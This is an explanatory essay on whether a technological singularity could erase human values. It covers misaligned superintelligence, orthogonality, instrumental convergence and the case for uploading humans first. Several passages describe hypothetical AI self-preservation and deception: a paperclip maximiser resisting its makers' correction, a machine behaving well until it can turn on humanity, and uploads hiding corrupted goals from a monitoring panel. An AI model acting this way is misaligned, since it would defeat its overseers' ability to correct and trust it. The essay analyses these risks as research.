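# Could a technological singularity extinguish human values? Misaligned superintelligence, imperfectly copied minds and what would count as a loss

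## What the question means and where it came from

A technological singularity is a period in which minds smarter than humans design still smarter ones, so fast that humans no longer steer events. People have been refining this argument about the future since about 1960. The smarter minds might be artificial intelligences or uploads, which are running software models of particular people's brains. Either kind would be humanity's successors, taking over from biological humans as the main shapers of the future.

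The question is whether such successors could end everything humans value, even if intelligence and civilisation continued without a break. "Human values" here means what people care about for its own sake, such as love, fairness, play, knowledge and freedom from suffering, and also how they would revise that list if they thought harder about it. A country that abolishes slavery after decades of argument has revised its values in a way its people can endorse, but if a software fault made a population lose all interest in its children, that would be a loss rather than a revision.

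### The singularity from Good to Chalmers

The argument, including the worry about the machines' aims, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) pointed out that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter. He concluded that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

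The standard version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It starts with a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, so people would never need to invent anything after the first such machine.

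Good added that that last claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into use, first in a 1983 opinion article and then, far more influentially, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The superhuman intelligence mattered more to him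 than how it arrived. He compared the change with the rise of human life on Earth and said that beyond it "our models must be discarded".

If Vinge is right about that, no one can claim to know in detail what the successors will care about. He did leave the starting conditions open to human choice, and most of the later debate about values is about those. He also thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which is that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

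In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated a loose sense of "singularity", in which technology changes ever faster with unpredictable results, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He kept to a sense between the two, Good's intelligence explosion, which he called the core sense.

Chalmers's argument has three premises. Before long there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon after that there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. Soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which he put at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. For the first, Chalmers argued, among other things, that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working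 emulation would be an AI. "Before long" meant within centuries, and "soon after" meant within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of interest in building such machines, or active efforts to stop them.

The strict sense is worth a little arithmetic, because it shows where the mathematical name comes from. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips, and that each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

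2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

An infinite number of speed doublings fits into four years. Chalmers also supposed that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four years run out, the machines think 1,024 times faster than at the start and are about 2.6 times as intelligent. Physical limits would stop the series at some point, but Chalmers replied that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so the process could still go very far.

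He assumed that it makes sense to compare the intelligence of very different systems on a single scale, though he granted that some people would dispute this. He also measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so as far as his argument goes, a superintelligence could transform the world without being conscious of anything.

### What an upload is

The basic plan comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The plan is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the usual version of the scan, technicians fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph the slices finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software then traces the cells from slice to slice to produce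 a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To learn, the model also needs the brain's update rules, the processes by which neurons and their connections change with experience. A computer then runs the model with a simulated body and environment. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal.

Sandberg and Bostrom supposed that the builders of an uploaded mind would need to understand only the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules, not how the brain as a whole produces thought. If that is right, a person's values could be copied into a computer without anyone having to write them down, which is much of the appeal of uploading.

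An emulation in this sense has to work the way the brain works, not just produce similar output. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

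### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) discussed the worry about human values alongside other catastrophes. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He sorted such outcomes into four classes, using "posthumanity" to mean a society of greatly enhanced beings that humans might one day become.

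In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, humans live on but never reach posthumanity, perhaps because a rigid world government stops all progress. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation develops in a direction that gradually and irreversibly eliminates the things we value, or leaves only a tiny fraction of the amount that was possible.

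Three of his entries cover most of this report's subject. The first is flawed superintelligence, which he listed as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, the machine has goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. For example, people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and puts its faulty goals into effect. The second, also a shriek, is take-over by a "transcending upload", a single uploaded person who enhances themselves far beyond everyone else and then shapes the world to their own taste. The third is a whimper in which evolution among posthuman minds wears away "our core values", because the ways of life that win the competition may not be the ones humans care about.

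The first of these fits its class rather badly. A "bang" requires intelligent life originating on Earth to die out, but a superintelligence that outlives its makers is itself such life. The case is a catastrophe because the surviving intelligence uses the solar system for something worthless, and calling that use worthless is a judgement about value. Bostrom acknowledged that shrieks also depend on such a judgement, since we cannot tell which scenarios belong in the class unless we know what is desirable. The same is true of whimpers, which he defined by what "we value".

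He thought the shrieks had a substantial probability and the evolutionary whimper a significant one. These were considered opinions, formed without data on how often such things happen. His classification is useful mainly because it separates the different outcomes that the phrase "end of humanity" covers.

### The end of the species and the end of its values

The human species could die out while human values carried on. Suppose that over a century or two everyone who wants to live on becomes an upload, the copies are good, and the last biological human dies of old age. The uploads still fall in love, bring up children of some sort, argue about justice and play games. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but by Bostrom's definition no existential disaster would have taken place. He would have counted it as a disaster, of the kind he calls a "crunch", if humanity had never become posthuman. Many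 people would disagree, for instance because they think human bodies or an unbroken line of human descent matter in themselves.

Human values could also disappear while the human species survives. Suppose someone instructs a superintelligence to keep the species from dying out. It keeps ten thousand people fed, healthy and permanently sedated, and uses the rest of the planet for its own purposes. The species survives, but nobody loves anyone, learns anything or chooses anything.

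Vinge had something close to this second case in mind when he wrote that physical extinction "may not be the scariest possibility". He pictured a world where minds of roughly human ability were still in demand as components of devices or larger minds. Some might only process signals, while others might be quite human-like but so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital. They would not be flesh-and-blood humans, but they might be the nearest thing to humans left. Even if we knew how many had survived, it would be hard to say whether such a world had kept a little of what people value or none of it.

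The definition of a loss also depends on which people count. Bostrom noted that many people alive today would like to reach a posthuman future themselves. If a good outcome has to include them, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He called this a deep problem about value and left it unsolved.

### How the loss could happen

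The most discussed way a singularity could extinguish human values is that the first superintelligence has the wrong goals. This could happen without anyone intending harm. In Bostrom's example of a machine told to solve a mathematical problem, the designers mistakenly make a subgoal its overriding goal, and the machine is powerful enough to carry it out. If the machine also gained lasting control, the result would be lock-in, a state in which no one can change the values that govern the future.

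Human values could also be lost through an upload, either because the wrong person was uploaded or because the copy was poor. Bostrom's entry covers only the first case. He supposed that a successful upload keeps the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness, and his villain is simply an egoist. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper about whom to upload first, also assumes that an emulation takes on the traits of the person scanned, but adds that its own experiences will go on shaping it. On that view, even a well-chosen person might become someone different after being uploaded.

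An imperfect copy of a mind is a different problem, and Bostrom's list has no separate entry for it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an emulation that shows the full range of typical human behaviour from one that matches a particular individual. An emulation could meet the first standard but not the second. It would then talk, learn and work like a person but not care about everything the original did, so it would have faulty goals despite its human origin.

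The remaining route does not require a mistake at the start. Many successors with decent values compete for resources, and those that give up a little of what they care about to work or copy themselves faster come to outnumber the rest. This is value drift, a change in what a mind or population cares about that it did not choose and would not have endorsed. Unlike lock-in, which requires a winner, this kind of drift can happen because no one wins the competition.

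Some writers on the subject fear a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and some hope to avoid one by uploading people first. Others warn that imperfect copies or competition among uploads would lose human values anyway. Some accept successors with values of their own, and some fear a busy future in which nobody is conscious. They disagree about whether one successor would take control, whether it would be an AI or an upload, and how far its values could differ from ours before the future is lost. They also disagree about how accurate an emulation must be to keep a person's values, and which outcomes count as a loss of humanity.

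## The case that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would erase human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument that a superintelligence would erase human values unless people took great care to prevent it. He claimed in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, warned a general audience of the same danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

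The argument has four premises. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Power and resources help with most goals, so the machine will try to get them. Human values have many parts, and a machine won't have them all unless someone succeeds in building them in. Finally, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop people from correcting it. If all four premises are true and the machine is able to take control, which is also disputed, then a single mistake in the goals it starts with would be permanent.

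### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of the idea that intelligence does not determine goals, the "orthogonality thesis", in *The Superintelligent Will*, and used it again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on a beach, or making as many paperclips as possible.

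Bostrom thought people find this hard to accept because they judge by the minds they know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains were nearly identical in design, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

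That shows only that strange minds are conceivable. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more direct argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a competent person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would work out very good ways of making cubes and wouldn't give up because cubes are dull. They then imagine a mind in which the same calculations drive its actions directly, with no family to feed and no interest in a less boring life. Better reasoning would make this mind better at producing cubes, and nothing in the reasoning would make it stop. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a strong form of the claim, that a mind needs to be no more complicated to want an outcome for its own sake than to work out how to bring it about for pay.

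The thesis is about which minds are possible, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it shows which ones people will build. Critics have complained that people use it to get from "a superintelligence could have terrible goals" to "it probably will". They are right that this step needs a further argument, which has to come from the nature of human values and the way developers make AI systems.

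### Would a rational mind discover what is right?

A natural objection is that any mind clever enough to take over the world would also see that paperclips are pointless. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers traced this disagreement back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, a fully rational being could have any values at all, while on Kant's, some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, Chalmers said we could expect a "morality explosion" alongside the intelligence explosion. The resulting machines would presumably be benign. They might also judge the values their makers gave them to be irrational and discard them, so people would have less control over the outcome but might get a better one.

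Chalmers saw gaps in this argument. A system might be intelligent without being rational, particularly if Kant's notion of rationality already includes morality. Values could also depend on intelligence without getting morally better as intelligence grows. He leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain, and he thought it far from obvious that reasoning and wanting are as separate in every AI, or even every human, as Hume supposed.

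Bostrom's counter-reply works even if Hume was wrong. He borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains normally unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom allowed that, but pointed out that the man could still be a brilliant planner, and planning ability is what would make a machine powerful. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack the ability to fully understand them and still outplan everyone on Earth. Or it might understand them but have a stronger desire for something else.

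Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to suppose that the machine understands morality better than people do. They think it could get top marks in an ethics exam. But it would still pick the option that leads to the most cubes, and its understanding of morality would not affect that choice.

This seems to me a weak basis for a Kantian argument, at least if the claim is that a superintelligence *must* turn out good.

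The counter-reply defeats that claim, but by narrowing "intelligence" to planning ability. A weaker version still stands, which is that the machines people actually build from material full of human moral argument tend to pick up moral concern as they become more capable. This is a claim about real machines, so no definition can refute it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a similar hope about powerful people, and asks whether they would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and whether that view would motivate them. The machine that passes the ethics exam has an accurate view but isn't motivated by it.

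### Why most goals lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, he lists five such aims, which are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

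Even a machine with a modest goal could acquire resources without limit. In Bostrom's example, a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and calculates a 99% chance that it counted correctly. Another check might reduce the chance of error from 1% to 0.1%, and the next to 0.01%. That chance never reaches zero, so unless checking works against its goal, the machine will keep checking and gathering resources to do so. A machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use matter from other solar systems to build defences and computers. Bostrom expected such expansion to eventually require few resources, because a single successful self-copying probe could start colonising a large part of the observable universe.

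A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi could endanger humans without hating them, because they might interfere and because their bodies and surroundings are matter it could use. While it is weak, cooperating with people may be the best way to get more digits. Bostrom warned that its behaviour would change as soon as it predicted that destroying humanity would yield more digits than cooperating. People could therefore learn little about its goals from its good behaviour before that point.

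The same reasoning explains why the machine would resist correction. Suppose it expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its present goal, and a thousand if its makers replace that goal with concern for human welfare. It compares these futures only by the number of paperclips, so its makers' other reasons for the change don't count, however good they are. Even a one-in-a-million chance of keeping its goal would yield a million paperclips on average, far more than the thousand it would get by giving in.

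Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make its promises believable, to satisfy others who care what its goals are, or to free the storage taken up by a goal it will hardly ever use. It might also have a final goal about what sort of agent to be, such as a compassionate one. This last exception matters because designers might try to build in a wish to accept correction. The paperclip calculation rests on the assumption that they failed or never tried. Bostrom also admitted that rival superintelligences would complicate all these incentives in ways nobody fully understands.

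### Why human values would be hard to hit

Arbital's *Complexity of value* points out that even if machines with wrong goals, such as paperclip maximisers, are possible, building a machine that does the right thing could still be easy if the right thing is simple to encode. Yudkowsky and other defenders of "complexity of value" deny that it is simple.

Human values are said to be complex in the sense defined by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who measured a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The digits of pi go on forever, but a short program can generate them, so their complexity is low. A photograph of a crowd has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the picture will reproduce it. Human values are supposed to be more like the photograph. The philosopher William Frankena once drew up a long list of things people value for their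 own sake, and *Complexity of value* claims that nobody could encode his list in a page of computer code. Many entries on the list would need long definitions to separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones.

Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that evolution never gave humans a single goal. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, but it worked by giving animals separate rewards for things like food and sex. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards, without any idea of spreading their genes. An engineer would have built in the single aim of spreading genes and let planning work out how to achieve it. If Yudkowsky is right, human values are leftovers from this process, with no simple principle behind them from which a machine could derive them.

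Yudkowsky's thesis rules out short recipes such as "maximise happiness". It doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn human values, because he stated it for an AI that has to be complete when its makers finish it and can't study people afterwards. He has also recommended designs that learn human values in detail. An AI that can read everything people have written has plenty of information about what they care about, and the remaining difficulty is getting it to care about the same things.

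Developers now produce AI systems largely by gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a system's internal numbers in many small steps so that its outputs score better. According to the 2025 book's online supplement, the only preferences that are especially easy to instil this way are complex, weird and unintended. In 2012, by contrast, Bostrom expected simple goals like calculating pi to be the easy ones. The two accounts disagree about what the wrong goal would look like, but both imply that developers would probably fail to instil the right one. The newer account concerns how training works, so evidence from present AI systems can count for or against it.

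### The mind that never gets bored

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that getting most human values right is not enough. His main example is a mind that has every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one extremely good experience and replays it until the end of time, using everything within its reach.

Yudkowsky expected most goal-driven minds to explore for a while and then settle on the best option they had found. A diner in a new city who wants good dinners and has no interest in variety would do the same, trying a few restaurants and then going back to the best one every night. Trying another is worthwhile only while the chance of finding somewhere better outweighs the risk of a worse meal. Humans also want some novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regarded as a quirk of our evolution that other minds need not share.

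Some arithmetic makes the difference vivid. Suppose that for a person each replay is worth half as much as the one before. If the first is worth 1, the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …,

which never gets above 2. For the mind without boredom, a trillion replays are worth a trillion. It would work very hard to bring about a future that the person values at less than two good afternoons.

The example shows that the parts of human value needn't simply add up. Some behave more like factors in a multiplication, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the parts did add up, losing one in a hundred might reduce the total by only about 1%. Yudkowsky gave two more cases. In one, a mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but doesn't care whether it really does either. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he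 wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He added that more than one omission would be fatal by itself, but not every one.

The boredom case also assumes that repetition makes a future nearly worthless, and not everyone agrees. If each replay takes place in a new mind with no memory of the others, nobody gets bored, and people who judge a future by its total happiness could call this one superb. The case assumes, too, that a mind could lose boredom and keep its other human values. Curiosity, play and friendship all seem to need new things to happen, so a mind that kept them would have reasons to vary its experiences. A mind that still respected other people's choices would also let them look for variety themselves.

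Some critics replied that boredom is useful to any mind with a lot left to explore, and that a mind spreading through the galaxy would keep meeting new problems. That is a fair point about engineering, but a machine could keep inventing better spacecraft while filling every planet with the same experience, repeated over and over.

Most importantly, the mind in the example controls nearly everything and pursues its goal as hard as it can. Without that control, a mind that never got bored would be odd but not disastrous. Formal results about goals that omit part of what matters also depend on conditions of this kind. Yudkowsky didn't try to prove his conclusion in the essay, and said that the full defence ran through about three-quarters of his blog posts on *Overcoming Bias*. The example is best taken as an illustration of how a near miss could be disastrous, and it doesn't indicate how likely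 one is.

### Killing everyone and leaving nothing of value

The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone is separate from the claim that nothing of value would replace them, though people often conflate the two. The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes only the first claim. *Value is Fragile* is about the second, and its argument would hold even if every human survived. In the online resources for chapter 5 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list separately the questions of what motive an AI would have for wiping us out and whether being replaced by something smarter would be a meaningful end for humanity.

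Human extinction and the loss of human values could each happen without the other. Chalmers imagined a machine that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. He didn't expect humans to survive it in the long run, but science would continue, so at least one thing people care about would outlive them. If a machine instead left Earth alone and turned the rest of the galaxy into titanium cubes, nobody would die, but almost everything the future could have contained would be lost.

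Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't spare the Earth, even though doing so would take very little of its resources. They illustrate this with a fable about birds who care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests. One bird hopes that rich, advanced aliens would devote a tiny fraction of their wealth to correct nests. Another replies that correct nests wouldn't be a priority for the aliens at all, not even a low one. Human survival would likewise be no priority for a superintelligence that only wanted to make cubes.

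The claim that everyone would die depends on the machine having no concern at all for people. If training left it with even a slight wish for people to live, and it controlled a galaxy, it could keep them alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. That would barely weaken the claim that the future would be nearly worthless, since the machine would still use the rest of the galaxy to make cubes. Its slight concern might also be distorted, like that of the machine that keeps its ten thousand humans sedated.

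The economist Robin Hanson proposed another way for humans to survive. He compared the conflict between humans and machines to the one between generations, and thought contracts and law could handle both, with the old paying the young to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers replied that humans might have too little to offer far more powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law, citing what has often happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. Hanson's plan was meant to avoid relying on the machines' values, but its success still depends on them.

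Even if the machine were conscious, that would not help much. A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* pointed out that a single conscious machine could still waste almost all the available resources on paperclips.

None of this is an objection to non-human successors as such. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of the 2025 book, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares oppose only building superintelligence soon, not building it eventually. Yudkowsky was open about this in 2009, when he said that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, and that this is what success would look like. But he believed such a galaxy would come about only if something that valued it worked to create it.

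He has also suggested that if an alien species had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, humans might want to be friends with it. This is in tension with his claim that a worthwhile future requires inheritance from human morals. On the more generous view, a successor needs the right values, wherever they came from. Inheritance then matters because a machine is so unlikely to acquire those values by accident.

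Bostrom described two ways a superintelligence might end up with values that people could predict. Its designers might succeed in giving it a particular goal, or a digital mind might inherit its motives from the human brain it was copied from. But he warned that uploading or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

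## The case that uploading people first would carry human values over

One response to this danger is to make uploads the first superhuman minds, because a good enough copy of an adult's brain would already contain that adult's values.

### What a copied brain would bring with it

Uploading people first would save programmers the work of defining human values in code. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that a programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define happiness in mathematical operations and memory addresses. He thought this was hopeless for any plausible human value.

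Bostrom also considered a machine that would pick up values from experience, as children do. Children form the concepts of a person and of wellbeing over several years, because human DNA does not contain them. Some inborn mechanism then makes the child care about people's wellbeing rather than about some arbitrary object. Nobody understands this mechanism well, and it probably works only in something built like a human brain. Bostrom reasoned that anyone who could make an accurate emulation would find it easier to start with an adult, who already has values. The copy would presumably include the mechanism too, so it could keep revising its values as humans do.

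People also have long experience of human motives such as ambition, loyalty and spite, and some idea of what to watch for. Bostrom agreed that an upload would be more likely to have human-like motives than to care only about paperclips, but added that whether this is reassuring depends on your view of human nature. He was less sure that uploads would be predictable in other ways, because we know what human minds can do as they are but not how they would respond to changes meant to make them smarter.

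### Who has argued for it

Chalmers gave an early version of this argument in 2010. He expected AIs based on human brains to share the basic values of the people they came from. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy discussed uploading as one way to enhance people so they could keep up with machines.

Eon Systems, a small San Francisco firm that hopes to build uploads, has made the boldest recent version of this case. In March 2026 it announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, meaning that a software model of a fly's brain was steering a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) also described a successful high-fidelity human upload as "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". He preferred this to a future in which a few laboratories build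 opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes for the best.

Andregg has a commercial interest in this claim. His post is partly a recruiting advertisement, and it thanks the company's advisers, who include Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg. The claim is also nearly true by definition, because an upload that lost your values wouldn't count as successful. The fly provides no evidence about whether human values would survive uploading.

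"Aligned" here means aligned with the person who was scanned, which benefits everyone else only if that person is decent. The same sentence of the post also describes the upload as "editable". Editing would help if a copy needed repairs, but anyone with the right access could also change what the copy cares about.

The Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* makes a weaker version of this argument, that emulation might teach us enough about human nature to help align AI systems. Researchers would then study the upload and wouldn't have to put it in charge of anything. A sceptical memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can study living people, whereas the usual scan needs a dead brain. I think that reply mostly succeeds, because making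 a machine care about human values is harder than teaching it what they are.

Bostrom described a stranger proposal, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that does address the machine's goal. It starts with a mathematically exact description of one person's brain and imagines that person working in a virtual room with an unlimited computer. The AI's goal is whatever that person would eventually write down as the right goal. Nobody has to run the emulation, because the AI only needs a definition to reason about. Researchers might get the definition without a brain scan, by recording gigabytes of a person's responses and specifying "the simplest model that fits these data". Christiano hoped this model would be an emulation of the person. If it merely imitated them, the AI would take its goal from the imitation.

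### Choosing people and having them check one another

A committee choosing whom to upload could examine decades of each candidate's behavior, such as how they treated subordinates or whether they gave up power when their term ended. AI developers have no such history to examine when they build a new system. *Uploading Brain into Computer* treats the choice of the first person as very important because an upload might soon become superintelligent.

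The choice of whom to upload would have to depend on character. Miller (2012), in *Singularity Rising*, imagined emulating the mathematician John von Neumann and running him a million times faster after twenty years of annual doublings in computer speed. The emulation would be excellent at mathematics, but we can infer little from someone's brilliance about what they would do with the world. Even a record of great virtue might not be enough. Bostrom doubted that anyone could predict how a good person would behave in utterly alien circumstances, with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world.

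Bostrom considered having uploads check one another for corruption. Developers would first give a new enhancement to a few uploads. A panel of their unenhanced peers would study the effects, and the other uploads would get the enhancement only if the panel found no corruption. Corrupted uploads would get no further upgrades and would lose their say in important decisions. Because a clever upload could hide its goals during a test, Bostrom wanted the monitoring to continue indefinitely.

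The computing bill for all this supervision need not be enormous. Suppose there are 1,000 working uploads, with one supervisor for every two workers, one higher supervisor for every two of those, and so on. The supervisors number

500 + 250 + 125 + … = 1,000

at most, so if each costs as much to run as a worker, supervision only doubles the bill. Bostrom gave the supervisors extraordinary powers, including the power to pause a subordinate, restore an earlier version or listen to its private thoughts.

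He admitted that the arrangement sounded like a North Korean labour camp, and suggested using volunteers who could withdraw at any time. A more basic problem is that the panel can validate its tests only on minds no cleverer than those that already exist, but then has to use them on cleverer ones. Small steps would help, but a project in a race might not have time for them. It is also odd to protect human values with a system that gives its members so little privacy or freedom, although a short emergency might justify it.

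### How much thinking uploads could do

Uploads might also solve the problem of AI goals. In Bostrom's example, a project is six months ahead of its rivals and its uploads run 100,000 times faster than biological brains. The uploads would have 50,000 subjective years to work out how to build a safe AI.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a much lower figure, about five times human speed, because the chips need time to finish each step of the simulation. A detailed brain model has to update its neurons every 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step has to fit into 10 microseconds, but the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to communicate.

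At that speed, an upload would do two and a half years of work in six months, so doing 50,000 years of work in that time would take 20,000 uploads. By the memo's central estimate, each upload needs the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or 400 million in total. The memo estimates that the world will have about 100 million by the end of 2027. Even with enough chips, 20,000 uploads working for two and a half years couldn't do everything one team could do in 50,000 years, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

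These are rough estimates, made with a lot of help from a language model, and they assume something like present hardware. A simpler brain model or purpose-built chips could raise the speed considerably. But advocates of uploading often assume that a mind would run enormously faster just by being digital, and that speed is harder to reach if the simulation has to be detailed enough to preserve someone's values. A simpler model might run faster because it leaves out something that matters.

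### The second transition

Bostrom's main objection in *Superintelligence* is that if uploads came first, humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to AI, instead of just the second. Fully artificial minds could eventually be more powerful than emulations of human brains, so somebody could still build one after uploads existed.

Proponents reply that uploads might handle the second transition better than we would. They would be faster and perhaps far more numerous than biological humans, which would narrow the gap between the AI and the people trying to control it. Uploads of unusually capable people would narrow it further. A leading project could also use its head start for safety research.

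Some invented numbers help here. Let *a* be the chance of losing human values if AI comes first, *u* the chance of losing them in the transition to uploads, and *b* the chance of losing them in the later transition to AI, given that the first went well. Uploads first is the better order when

(1 − *u*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

The percentages below are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

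| Order of events | Loss in the upload transition | Loss in the AI transition | Chance that human values survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | none | 40% | 60% |
| Uploads first, no better than us at handling AI | 15% | 40% | 51% |
| Uploads first, and they halve the AI risk | 15% | 20% | 68% |
| Uploads first, they halve the AI risk, but uploading is riskier | 30% | 20% | 56% |

If uploading carries a 15% risk, uploading people first is worthwhile only if the uploads bring the later AI risk below about 29%. Someone who puts the original AI risk at only 10% should reject the plan, because even if uploads made the AI transition perfectly safe, the chance of success would fall from 90% to 85%. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without the numbers. He thought uploads would probably reduce the risk of the later AI transition, but he found the effect on total risk very unclear and thought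 the plan should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humans managing AI.

He was also unsure about another supposed advantage, that an upload transition would be slower and so leave more time to correct mistakes. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, goes further, giving an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulations. If she is right, the first transition could be rushed too.

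The table also leaves out the possibility that a push for uploads produces a dangerous AI based on partial knowledge of the brain, without ever producing an upload. And it assumes that uploads could arrive first, although Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that a human brain running on a computer is probably decades away.

### Would powerful humans be any safer?

Even a perfect upload would still be human, and people with great power have often used it cruelly. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether uploads would be more trustworthy than AI systems. Developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and by the time uploads exist they will have put far more effort into designing and testing AI.

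This seems to me a good reason not to prefer an upload to an AI that has passed demanding tests. It is less persuasive to someone who expects a misaligned machine to pass those tests by behaving well until it is strong enough to stop. An upload could do the same. But a selfish human ruler would probably still want friends, music and good food, so some of what people value might survive even if the wrong person were uploaded.

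Defenders can also reply that many uploads could share power, so that each has allies against anyone who tries to take over. The uploads would have to be copies of many different people, because copies of one person would start with the same blind spots and share any error in the original scan.

Sharing power among uploads would make AI harder to delay. A single group of uploads in firm control could postpone AI for as long as it liked, which would make the second transition much safer. Many independent groups would have to agree to wait, and any one of them might fear that another was cheating. Spreading power therefore limits the damage a bad or badly copied upload could do, but it increases the risk from AI.

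### What the copy has to be like

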